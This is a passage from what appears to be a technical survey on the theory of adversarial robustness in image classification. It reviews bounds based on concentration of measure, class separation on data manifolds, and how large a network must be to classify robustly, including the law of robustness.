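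For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, the bound is below zero even for evenly spread data. A better proof could not strengthen it much in general, because a classifier that checks only whether the first pixel value exceeds 1/2 gives each label half of the cube, and about 94 per cent of the cube is farther than 8/255 from its boundary. Shafahi and colleagues obtain a stronger ℓ∞ bound for classes whose labels cover a very small part of the cube, and with 1,000 classes at least one must be that small.

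If the data lie exactly on a manifold of dimension below d, the peak density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the data positive volume, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy data. This reply is valid, but the resulting bound is very weak. For a flat 20-dimensional patch of side 1 in the 3,072-dimensional cube, with noise of up to 8/255 added to each of the other coordinates, the bound is above zero only when δ is at least about 52, which is close to the cube's longest diagonal of 55.

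Shafahi and colleagues use a "big MNIST" example to separate the effect of dimension from that of density. They replace each pixel of a digit with a b × b block of copies, which multiplies the ambient dimension by b². They prove that the best achievable robustness does not change if the ℓ2 radius grows by a factor of b, because a classifier can average each block to undo the enlargement. The peak density also grows, which offsets the increase in dimension. They also compared MNIST enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has about as many coordinates. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR images being more spread out, although they could not measure the density directly.

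### Data generated from a few numbers

A bound below zero does not imply that a robust classifier exists. Suppose the data evenly fill a cube of side 1/2. The peak density is enormous, but one can stretch the cube to full size, double the radius to match, and apply the theorem again. Concentration of measure can therefore occur inside the set where the data lie.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, apply this idea to a low-dimensional set. They assume that a generator turns k independent standard normal numbers, called latent numbers, into an image. If the generator has Lipschitz constant Λ, and the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label changes under some on-manifold perturbation of length at most δ is at least

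1 − √(π/2) × exp(−δ² / (2Λ²)).

At δ = 2Λ this is 83 per cent. Scaling the images to match the average length of the latent vectors gives a typical image a length of about √k. For Λ = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is then 45 per cent of that length for k = 20, 20 per cent for k = 100 and 2 per cent for k = 10,000. These figures do not depend on the ambient dimension d. A low intrinsic dimension therefore weakens this impossibility result, but staying on the manifold does not by itself protect a classifier.

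The theorem covers every change of label, including changes that turn the image into a real member of another class. For a perfect classifier, it implies that most images lie close to images of a different class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent variables. This does not rule out a generator that jumps from one class to another, which fits the union of manifolds hypothesis.

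They also show how to turn on-manifold robustness into robustness against all perturbations. Given a classifier f, the new classifier moves an input to the nearest point on the manifold and then applies f. If an attacker moves an image on the manifold by a distance t, the nearest manifold point is at most t from the altered image, and so at most 2t from the original. A classifier that withstands on-manifold changes shorter than 2δ therefore yields one that withstands all changes shorter than δ. The thousands of off-manifold directions thus reduce the radius for which a robust classifier exists by at most a factor of two, although finding the nearest manifold point may be hard.

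For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent numbers and compared their limit with real networks. The bound implies that a quarter of images can change label under a perturbation of at most 10 per cent of the image's length. The perturbations that fooled trained networks on a quarter of images were much smaller:

| Network | On-manifold | Any direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 0.59% | 0.02% |
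| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Even the adversarially trained network was about 12 times less robust on the manifold than the limit allows. Its robustness in all directions was about a quarter of its on-manifold robustness. Moving each input to the nearest manifold point before classifying it would guarantee at least half.

### What a robust classifier requires of the data

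In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They place all inputs in a ball B of radius 1 and measure perturbations in ℓ2. They prove that if some classifier has robust error at most τ, then at least one class has at least 1 − τ of its probability inside a set of volume at most C × exp(−dδ), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

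For the proof, let A be that region, and let A⁻ be the part of A at least δ from its edge. All images of the class that withstand every attack lie in A⁻. Placing a ball of radius δ around every point of A⁻ gives a larger set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower limit on the volume of this larger set, so

Vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/d) + δ × Vol(B)^(1/d).

Since A fits inside B, the inequality still holds with Vol(A) in place of Vol(B). Rearranging gives Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − δ)^d × Vol(A), which is at most exp(−dδ) × Vol(A).

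This requirement is weaker than it sounds. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has only about 10^−141 of the volume of a ball of radius 1, so a set can have exponentially small volume and still come close to every point in the larger ball. The proof also assumes that the data stay at least δ away from the edge of B, which already confines them to a ball of radius 1 − δ. The theorem does not limit the set's dimension.

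Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether image classes meet the volume condition. They shrank photographs to several sizes and measured the smallest box aligned with the principal components that contained every image in a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. At volumes this small, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is negative. The estimate is rough because each class had only 300 original photographs, and the rest were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies.

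The networks they trained were vulnerable anyway. They measured how large a perturbation was needed to make an adversarially trained network misclassify 90 per cent of the seed photographs it had classified correctly. As the image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4 brightness levels to 1.7. The perturbation's total ℓ2 length rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, because there were 39 times as many values to change. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

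### Why separated sets are enough

Small volume cannot guarantee robustness, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on distance. Suppose each class c has a set S_c that contains at least 1 − τ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2δ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust error at most τ + γ. It assigns label c to every point within δ of S_c, except points also within δ of another class's set, whose label hardly matters.

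The factor of two plays the same role here as in the separation 2ε. Pal and colleagues suggest that a different construction might need a distance of only δ, but this cannot work in general. If two classes are less than 2δ apart, an attacker can alter an image from each so that the results are identical.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the existence result to other distances, including the number of changed pixels. Neither version gives a practical way to check the condition on real data or to find the sets S_c, as *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) points out.

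An example on the sphere shows how the impossibility bound can fail to constrain such data. Class 1 occupies the cap of points within an angle of 0.1 of a pole P, with density proportional to 1/sin^(d−2) θ at angle θ from P. The ring of points at angle θ has area proportional to sin^(d−2) θ, so the two factors cancel and every angle between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so V_c is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous.

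A classifier that labels the cap 1 and everything else 2 makes no ordinary errors. An attacker can push a class 1 point out of the cap only if the point starts within δ of the edge, and a fraction δ/0.1 of class 1 points do. Almost no class 2 points lie near the cap, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area is close to the equator. The total robust error is therefore about 5δ for δ up to 0.1, regardless of d. At δ = 0.05, half of class 1 is vulnerable, compared with at least 98.7 per cent of an evenly spread class in 3,072 dimensions.

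The classes in this example touch, so at δ = 0.1 every class 1 point is vulnerable. Pal and colleagues also consider a version in which class 2 lies within a quarter turn of the opposite pole. This leaves a gap of about 1.47 between the classes, so a classifier with its boundary halfway across the gap is robust to every perturbation shorter than 0.73.

### Measured separation between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took four image datasets and measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, which must exceed the perturbation radius for a robust classifier to exist.

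| Collection | Radius δ in their tests | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half of the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two that are identical but labeled differently, and one that is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. In every dataset, half the distance is greater than the radius, though in SVHN it is only 1.5 times the radius.

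If entire classes are separated in this way, there is an explicit robust classifier. For two classes, let X₊ and X₋ be the sets of all possible images of each, at least 2ε apart, and define

f*(x) = [dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊)] / (2ε).

An image in X₊ is at distance 0 from X₊ and at least 2ε from X₋, so its score under f* is at least 1. Likewise, an image in X₋ scores at most −1. Moving an image by one unit changes each distance by at most one, so f* has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. A perturbation of length δ < ε therefore cannot change the sign of the image's score. With several classes, the classifier picks the nearest class. If the CIFAR-10 measurement held for whole classes, ε would be 0.106, and a perturbation of 8/255 could lower a score of 1 to no less than about 0.70.

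Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, whereas the theorem is about every image a class can contain. This matters because high-dimensional samples are almost always separated in ℓ∞. If 50,000 images of pure noise were labeled by coin flips, the chance that a given pair differed by less than 0.212 in all 3,072 values would be about 10^−1294. The collection would therefore pass the same test, as would new noise images compared with it, but no classifier could predict the new labels better than chance. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the related objection that an image in a separated dataset can still be closer to another class than to its own.

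Human judgement is better evidence that natural classes are separated. Pal and colleagues argue that a small change to a picture of a dog will hardly ever make it a picture of a cat, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats human vision as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist for many tasks. People are far more robust than ordinary networks to perturbations of this size, though not perfectly so.

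The existence of f* does not make it easy to learn, because computing it requires knowing every possible image of each class. When Yang and colleagues applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy was about 93 per cent on training images and 44 per cent on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that such a gap can be unavoidable. It constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy. On average over the family, however, the classifier learned by any algorithm has robust accuracy below 51 per cent. In these tasks, the label is an arbitrary function of features that an attacker cannot change, but it can also be read from one feature that an attacker can change. Because the function is arbitrary, a learner can predict new labels only from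 the feature that an attacker can change.

### Low dimension without separation

A manifold of dimension below d has zero volume, so low-dimensional data meet the volume condition, even with a little noise in each pixel. But if the two classes lie on parallel wires 0.01 apart in a 3,072-dimensional space, the data have intrinsic dimension 1 and no classifier is robust on both classes beyond a radius of 0.005. Pal and colleagues give an example in which the classes lie along two thin sheets that cross. Points near the crossing are ambiguous, and the robust error of their classifier is at most about 2δ plus half the thickness of the sheets.

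Conversely, a robust classifier can exist even when the data have the full ambient dimension. If two classes fill solid balls of radius 1 whose centres are 4 apart, a flat boundary midway between them withstands every perturbation shorter than 1. Separation between classes guarantees a robust classifier, and some concentration is necessary for one. Low intrinsic dimension is one form of concentration, but the distance between classes has to be established separately.

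## How large a network must be to be robust on a manifold

When classes are well separated, the function f* classifies them robustly, but a network must represent f* or another robust classifier with a limited number W of parameters. Li and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on W for several versions of this task. The bounds apply to ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. In the table, c is δ/ε, the perturbation radius divided by half the separation, and the formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors.

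| Task | Size that is enough | Size needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly fit N training points | Nd | √(Nd) |
| Robustly classify unseen points of separated classes | ((1 − c)ε)^(−d) | (2ε)^(−d/2), even with no attacker |
| Robustly classify unseen points of separated classes that a flat boundary can divide | ((1 − c)ε)^(−d) | (2ε)^(−(d − 1)/6) |
| Classify unseen points on a k-dimensional manifold, with the attacker also confined to it | ((1 − c)ε/√d)^(−k̃), with k̃ of order k log d | (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2) |

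Fitting the training points takes a network of moderate size, while every other task in the table can take an exponentially large one.

### Fitting the training points

A network robustly fits a training set of N points if it correctly labels every input within δ of every training point. For δ below ε/2, Li and colleagues construct such a network by giving each positive training point its own small subnetwork. The subnetwork computes the distance from the input to its point and converts that distance into a number, which is above 3/4 if the distance is at most δ and below 1/(2N) if the input is near a negative point. The full network adds these numbers, multiplies the sum by 4 and subtracts 5/2. Near a positive point, the result is above 4 × 3/4 − 5/2 = 1/2. Near a negative point, the numbers, of which there are at most N, add up to less than 1/2, so the result is below −1/2. Each distance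 involves all d coordinates, so the network needs about Nd parameters, or 1.5 × 10^8 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Such a network may have no robustness on new images. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, combine it with an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust. The combined network uses the memorised label within δ of a training image and the ordinary classifier everywhere else. This adds only about Nd parameters to the ordinary classifier. The combined network fits the training set robustly and labels new images well, but an attacker can fool it on them. Li and Li offer this as a model of what adversarial training produces. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, an adversarially trained network had ordinary test accuracy above 80 per cent and robust test accuracy of nearly 50 per cent. The model fits the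 gap between those figures but does not explain why robust test accuracy is that high, so real networks must learn some robustness that carries over to new images.

The number of parameters needed for a robust fit also depends on the radius. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how this number changes with c for ℓ2 perturbations. If c is at most 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, the same number needed to fit N arbitrary points with no attacker. Robustness then requires no extra parameters, but for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072 this holds only up to c = 7 × 10^−8. Above c = 1/(5√d), or 0.0036 for the same d, their construction needs about Nd²c⁴ parameters, or Ndc² counting only nonzero parameters.

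They also proved that the first layer must have at least c² × min(N − 1, d) units, using a dataset in which one class contains only the origin and the other contains the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes. Half the separation is 1/2, so the attacker can move each point by c/2. By moving both the origin and an axis point, the attacker can produce any difference within c of that axis point. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix with m rows, and if the matrix maps the difference between two inputs to zero, the network gives both the same output. The differences that the matrix maps to zero form a subspace of dimension at least d − m, and some axis point always lies within √(m/d) of such a subspace. The network can therefore be robust only if c is at most √(m/d), so m must be at least c²d. For c = 0.3 and d = 3,072, that is about 276 units.

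Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied width, the number of units in the widest layer. For networks narrower than d, they showed that a width of order log N is necessary and sufficient to fit any N separated points at a radius that does not shrink as N grows. When this width is far below d, it is sufficient only for small radii, so the result does not conflict with the bound of Kim and colleagues. The lower bound on width is weak at realistic sizes, requiring only three units for N = 50,000 and c = 0.3. Egosi and colleagues also showed that a width of d + 6 is enough for every radius below ε, which removes the restriction to δ < ε/2.

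Both groups build their narrow networks by projecting the data onto m randomly chosen directions. This shrinks the distances between data points to about √(m/d) times their original length. The attacker's perturbation need not shrink, because the attacker can aim all of it along the directions the projection keeps. Therefore m has to grow with c²d.

### Why unseen points can require an exponential size

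Li and colleagues proved their main lower bound using classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly. For example, with three coordinates, ε = 0.1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, we can start with a 5 by 5 grid of points on the horizontal plane at height 1/2, with neighbouring points 0.2 apart, and move each point up or down by 0.001. The points above the plane form one class and the points below it form the other. Any two points are still at least 0.2 apart, which is 2ε.

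An attacker with a radius of 0.001 or more can push every point back onto the plane. A robust classifier must therefore give each of the 25 original grid positions the label of the point nudged from it. There are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible patterns of nudges, and each gives a pair of classes that meets the conditions. If networks of a given size could robustly classify all these pairs, they could label the 25 grid positions in every possible way, so their VC dimension would be at least 25.

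In d coordinates the grid has n = K^(d−1) points, where K is 1/(2ε) rounded down. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most about W², so perfect robustness for every pattern requires W to grow exponentially with d. Allowing some errors does not help much. If the networks may mislabel a tenth of the points, an averaging argument shows that they can still label some set of half the grid points in at least 1.26^n ways, so their VC dimension must be at least n/20. The proof also has to combine networks with different layouts into one larger network of up to W³ parameters, which weakens the final bound to about K^((d−1)/6). For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10^357 parameters.

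The result holds for any family of classifiers whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, so a different network design would not avoid it. By the same counting argument, much smaller networks fail on nearly every pattern of nudges.

Without an attacker, the task is easy. A linear classifier with about d parameters makes no errors, and a fast algorithm can learn one with error β from roughly d/β² examples. Points in different classes are 0.2 apart, but the classifier's flat boundary passes within 0.001 of every point. A flat boundary that stayed more than δ from both classes would be robust. Robustness therefore depends on how complicated a boundary must be to stay more than δ from the data, not just to separate the classes.

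Li and Li state a version of the lower bound for data that some network of polynomial size classifies accurately but not robustly. The nudged grid is an example, since a linear classifier, which is a very small network, classifies it accurately. Separation alone does not guarantee that even ordinary classification is easy. If any separated labelling of the cube is possible, a network may need about (2ε)^(−d/2) parameters without any attacker. Networks of practical size classify photographs accurately, so the labels of photographs must be far more orderly than the labellings in that bound.

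### When the data and the attacker stay on a manifold

For data on a k-dimensional manifold, the upper bound of Li and colleagues replaces the exponent d with k̃, which is of order k log d. The function f* has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε, so after a perturbation of length cε its score is still at least 1 − c away from zero, on the correct side. Any network that stays within 1 − c of f* everywhere on the manifold therefore correctly labels every perturbed point that lies on the manifold.

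The proof builds this network by covering the manifold with small patches and projecting each patch onto k̃ random directions. The projection keeps the relative distances within a patch almost unchanged, so f* becomes a function on a k̃-dimensional cube. The network approximates that function from its values on a grid, and the number of grid points produces the exponent k̃. The projection also shrinks all distances, which makes the function steeper and puts √d into the formula. The network then blends its approximations on the patches using weights that add to 1. The theorem assumes that simple piecewise polynomials can serve as these weights.

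The lower bound comes from packing points onto the manifold. If two points are at least 2ε√d apart in ℓ2, some coordinate differs by at least 2ε, so they are far enough apart in ℓ∞ to carry different labels. A family of networks that can fit every labelling of the packed points must have a VC dimension at least as large as the number of points. The proof assumes the manifold has non-negative Ricci curvature, which roughly means that balls on it are no larger than balls in flat space. The proof doesn't involve an attacker, so the bound also applies to ordinary classification.

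A more serious limitation for robustness is that the upper bound only covers attacks that stay on the manifold. The network approximates f* there and can output anything elsewhere. The random projections suggest how the network might fail off the manifold. With k̃ = 200 and d = 3,072, projection shrinks distances along the manifold to about a quarter of their length, but an off-manifold perturbation along the projected directions keeps its full length. After projection, it looks like a step on the manifold about four times as long.

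### A nearest-neighbour network for the whole tube

A simpler network is robust to attacks in every direction. It uses an η-net, a finite set of points from the two classes such that every point of each class lies within η of a chosen point of the same class. The network finds the chosen point nearest to its input and returns that point's label.

Suppose an attacker moves a point x of class A by at most δ, to x′. Some chosen point of class A lies within η of x, so it lies within δ + η of x′. Every chosen point of class B lies at least 2ε from x, so it lies at least 2ε − δ from x′. The label is correct if δ + η < 2ε − δ, which is the same as

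δ < ε − η/2.

This argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for any norm and any direction of attack, and the network is correct on the whole tube around the data.

A ReLU network can carry out the search exactly. In ℓ∞, the search needs only absolute values and maxima, which the network can compute as |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0) and max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0). The distance to one chosen point therefore takes on the order of d parameters. In ℓ2, the squared distance from x to a chosen point z is ‖x‖² − 2z·x + ‖z‖². Since ‖x‖² is the same for every z, the network can compare distances using only the remaining terms, which are linear in x. In both norms, the total size is on the order of d times the number of chosen points.

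The ambient dimension therefore multiplies the size of the network but does not enter the exponent. This is the favourable case of the earlier covering calculation, where one label applies across the full thickness of the tube. Because the network compares distances, it does not need to store labels for separate regions inside the tube.

For CIFAR-10, the measured ℓ∞ separation suggests an ε of about 0.1, so the usual radius of 8/255 makes c about 0.3. With η = 0.1, the network withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.05, which is more than 8/255. Suppose the classes lie in a flat k-dimensional patch with sides of length 1, cut into cubes of side 0.2 so that each cube holds only one class or lies in a gap. The network then needs at most 5^k chosen points, one at the centre of each cube, which is about 10^7 for k = 10 and 3 × 10^17 for k = 25. Multiplying by d gives about 3 × 10^10 parameters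 for k = 10, which is feasible, and 10^21 for k = 25, which is not. If class boundaries cut through the cubes, cubes of side 0.1 and up to 10^k chosen points may be necessary.

The published upper bound is far larger for the same values. With d = 3,072, k = 25, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the quantity (1 − c)ε/√d is about 1/790. Raising it to the power −25, which assumes that k̃ is no larger than k, gives more than 10^72. If k̃ is k ln d, the result is about 10^580. The bound shows how the size grows with k, but its value at any particular k is a poor guide to the network size actually needed.

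The published lower bound is vacuous at these values. It raises 2ε√(d/k), which is about 2.2, to a negative power, so the result is less than 1. At ε = 0.1, the bound remains vacuous until k reaches 123. This happens because the packed points are spaced 2ε√d apart in ℓ2, or about 11, while the diagonal of a 25-dimensional patch with sides of length 1 is only 5.

Counting directly in ℓ∞ gives a lower bound on the network size for this patch. The centres of its 5^k cubes are 0.2 apart, so they can be labelled in any combination. A family of networks that handles every combination needs a VC dimension of at least 5^k, and so at least about 5^(k/2) parameters. For k = 25 that is 5 × 10^8, ignoring constants and logarithms. The hardest labelling of the patch therefore needs between 5 × 10^8 and roughly 10^21 parameters. The uncertainty in k matters even more, because different estimators put the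 dimension of CIFAR-10 anywhere from 7 to 96, and 5^k then ranges from about 80,000 to 10^67.

Real manifolds are curved and may have much more volume than this patch. To build a net on one, pick points from the classes one at a time, each at least η in ℓ2 from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. Balls of radius η/2 around the chosen points do not overlap. A lemma that Li and colleagues take from work by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger gives a minimum for the amount of manifold inside each ball, so the number of chosen points is at most

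Vol(M) / [ cos^k θ × V_k × (η/2)^k ], where sin θ = η/(4τ).

Here Vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, τ is its reach, and V_k is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. If the reach is at least 2η, the factor cos^k θ is at least 0.82 for k = 25, so the curvature hardly matters. The volume matters much more because the limit is proportional to it.

Kim and colleagues' result for very small radii, where robustness requires no extra parameters, cannot reduce the network size needed here. To cover the manifold by memorising N points, a network must be robust within a radius of at least η around each point. For N points to cover a k-dimensional patch of side 1, η must be at least about N^(−1/k)/2, which is far larger than the radii, of order 1/N, to which their result applies.

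The nearest-neighbour network settles only the question of representation. Its construction starts from a chosen set of points with known labels, and does not establish how many random examples would be needed to obtain such a set.

### Approximating functions on manifolds

Research on ordinary learning has also found that the intrinsic dimension determines the exponent. In this work, the network has to approximate a real-valued function on the manifold, and nobody perturbs the input. Smoothness makes the task easier. For a function with smoothness β, where β = 1 allows corners but limits the slope and β = 2 also limits the curvature, typical theorems say that a network with W parameters can reach an error of at most

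C × W^(−β/k).

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(k/β) times as many parameters. For k = 20, that is about a million times as many if β = 1 and a thousand times if β = 2.

The constant C usually depends on the ambient dimension d. *Low dimensional approximation and generalization of multivariate functions on smooth manifolds* (Labate and Shi, 2024) compares earlier results for β up to 1, in which C grew in proportion to d^β in one case and to (d log d)^(β/k) in another. Labate and Shi removed d from the constant by measuring the size of the hidden layers alone, since the input layer must always grow with d. Their method projects the manifold onto a lower-dimensional space while almost preserving its distances, but it replaces k in the exponent with a larger effective dimension, which is about 19,872 × k for a unit sphere of dimension k. They acknowledge that their estimate is therefore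 useful only when d is much larger than k, and they expect that better proofs could reduce the factor. For data with 3,072 coordinates, the effective dimension exceeds d even when k = 1, so the estimate gives no improvement.

Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, proved a lower bound that does not depend on the ambient space at all. They measure the flexibility of a family of functions by its pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. It is the largest number of points for which one can set a threshold at each point so that the family contains a function for every pattern of values above and below the thresholds. If a family has pseudo-dimension n, then for some function with bounded slope its best approximation has an error of at least about

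C × (n + log n)^(−1/k)

once n is large enough. For functions with s bounded derivatives, the exponent becomes −s/k. In the first bound, C depends on the manifold's dimension, volume and curvature, and on how the theorem measures the functions and the error, but not on d.

The proof resembles the one with the nudged grid. Tan and colleagues fill the manifold with B non-overlapping balls of radius r and place a smooth bump on each, pointing up or down. At least 2^(B/16) of these patterns differ from one another on at least a quarter of the balls. A family with pseudo-dimension n can approximate only about C^n functions that are this different, so it fails to approximate some pattern unless n is at least proportional to B. The number of balls that fit grows like r^(−k), and the height of the bumps shrinks with r, which gives the exponent −1/k. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound nearly matches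 what ReLU networks can achieve, so no other family with the same pseudo-dimension could do much better on the hardest functions.

These rates describe how the size grows as the error tends to zero, but a robust classifier only has to stay within a fixed error of 1 − c from f*, so the constants matter more than the rate. Li and colleagues point out that an existing approximation proof for manifolds, applied directly to their problem, would give a size of about exp(k²), because its constant also grows exponentially with k. They developed their own construction with random projections to avoid this.

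Although the exponent k/s falls as s grows, extra smoothness reduces the network size only if the labels vary over distances much longer than ε. The score of a robust classifier may have to change from 1 to −1 across a gap of 2ε, so even a smoothed version of f* has s-th derivatives of the order of ε^(−s). Applying the theorem then requires multiplying the function by ε^s, which also reduces the permitted error to about ε^s. At that error, the network size error^(−k/s) is about ε^(−k) parameters, whatever the value of s.

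### Labels that need fewer parameters

All these lower bounds apply to the hardest labelling or function in a large collection. They come from counting the small regions of the manifold whose labels could vary independently, and a network needs that many degrees of freedom only if the labels do vary that way. Suppose one class fills a flat k-dimensional patch, and the other fills an identical patch shifted by 2ε along a coordinate that is constant on each patch. A classifier that thresholds this coordinate midway between the patches is robust for every ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radius below ε, and it needs only a few parameters whether k is 2 or 2,000.

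Robust classification can still require a large network when each class lies on its own connected piece of manifold. The two patches can be parallel sheets, one about 2ε above the other, that rise and fall together. Where the sheets rise by 2ε, the lower one reaches the height that the upper one has elsewhere, so the correct label at that height depends on whether the sheets have risen at that position. If they can rise or stay flat independently over each cell of a grid, the network must again produce every labelling of the grid, and the number of cells is exponential in k. A larger reach would help here, because gentler bends leave room for fewer separate rises. The union of manifolds hypothesis therefore needs further limits on the shape of the pieces before it can imply that a small network is enough.

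A class might also consist of a few tight clusters. The nearest-neighbour network would then need only one chosen point per cluster, provided every member lay within η of that point. With ε = 0.1 and a radius of 8/255, η can be at most about 0.14, so each pixel value of every image in the cluster could differ from that of the chosen image by at most about 14 per cent of the full range. Images of cats in different poses and against different backgrounds differ by much more than this. Clusters would have to form in some other representation of the images, and an attacker could exploit any weakness in the step that computes that representation.

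Labels may also depend on a sequence of simpler steps. Labate and Shi cite work showing that deep networks can represent such functions efficiently, because each step may involve only a few quantities even if the whole function involves thousands. For a robust classifier, the steps must also be stable. If each of ten steps can double a disturbance, together they can make it about a thousand times larger, and a small network that labels clean images correctly would not be robust.

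Human vision is some evidence that natural labels have a helpful structure of this kind, since the brain is limited in size, but it does not show how large an artificial network must be. Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because practical networks cannot express a robust classifier, not because of the training algorithms. Their theorems show that this can happen for some separated data. Showing that it happens for photographs would require a lower bound on network size for the labels that photographs actually have, and counting all possible labellings cannot provide one.

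## How many parameters a smooth fit to the training data needs

The exponential lower bounds on network size apply to the hardest way of labelling a whole manifold. Other results concern how many parameters a network needs to fit N training examples, whose labels are partly random, without becoming too steep. For data that fill all d dimensions, such a smooth fit takes about Nd parameters, while a fit with no limit on steepness takes about N. For data on a suitable k-dimensional manifold, a smooth fit takes about Nk.

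### The law of robustness

Suppose each label is a number between −1 and 1 that includes some random noise, and let σ² be the average variance of that noise. No predictor can have a mean squared error below σ² on new examples, so a network whose training error is well below σ² has fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on how smooth such a network can be. With high probability over the choice of training examples, every network with W parameters and a training error of at most σ² − a has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

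(a/σ) × √(Nd/W),

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The inputs here have a typical length of about 1. For fixed a and σ, keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes on the order of Nd parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 1.5 × 10^8, compared with 50,000 under the usual rule that fitting N numbers takes N parameters.

A steeper function needs fewer parameters. If the Lipschitz constant Λ may be as large as 10, the requirement falls a hundredfold, to Nd/100. A score of 1 then keeps its sign under any perturbation shorter than 1/10, a tenth of the typical length of an input. At Λ = √d the requirement is N, so robustness within a radius of about 1/√d needs no extra parameters. For d = 3,072, that radius is 1.8 per cent of an input's length. The number of nonzero parameters in Kim and colleagues' construction for fitting separated points scales the same way, as Nd times the square of the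 relative radius. The law also holds, up to a logarithm, when only nonzero parameters are counted.

For networks with D layers and weights of moderate size, DW replaces W in the law. This is consistent with the earlier result that about √N parameters can fit N points, because networks that small must be very deep to fit them.

### Isoperimetry and the proof

The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant Λ and every t ≥ 0,

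P[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cΛ²)).

Gaussian data scaled to a typical length of 1 satisfy this with c = 1, and data spread evenly on a sphere or in a cube satisfy it with a similar constant. For d = 3,072 and Λ = 1, such a function stays within 0.1 of its average on all but about one input in two million.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the network must fit them exactly. If a fixed function with values between −1 and 1 has an average of at most 0, it can equal +1 only where it exceeds its average by at least 1. A random input satisfies this with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cΛ²)). About N/2 of the examples have the label +1, and to fit them the function must equal +1 at all of them, which has probability roughly exp(−Nd/(4cΛ²)). If the average is above 0, the same argument applies to the label −1.

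A network can choose among many functions, so the second step is a union bound. The chance that some function in a family fits is at most the number of functions times the chance for each one. If every parameter takes one of M values, there are M^W functions, and the family can fit the labels only if

W × log M ≥ Nd/(4cΛ²), approximately.

Solving for Λ gives the law. Bubeck and Sellke handle continuous parameters by rounding each one to a fine grid, which changes the function very little. When the labels are only partly noise, they show that a function with training error below σ² must correlate with the noise, and then bound the probability of such a correlation in the same way.

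The omitted constants can be large. With 32-bit parameters, log M is about 22. For 50,000 examples of Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions, the coin-flip argument with Λ = 1 gives a lower bound of about 1.7 million parameters, roughly 1/90 of Nd.

### What the assumptions contribute

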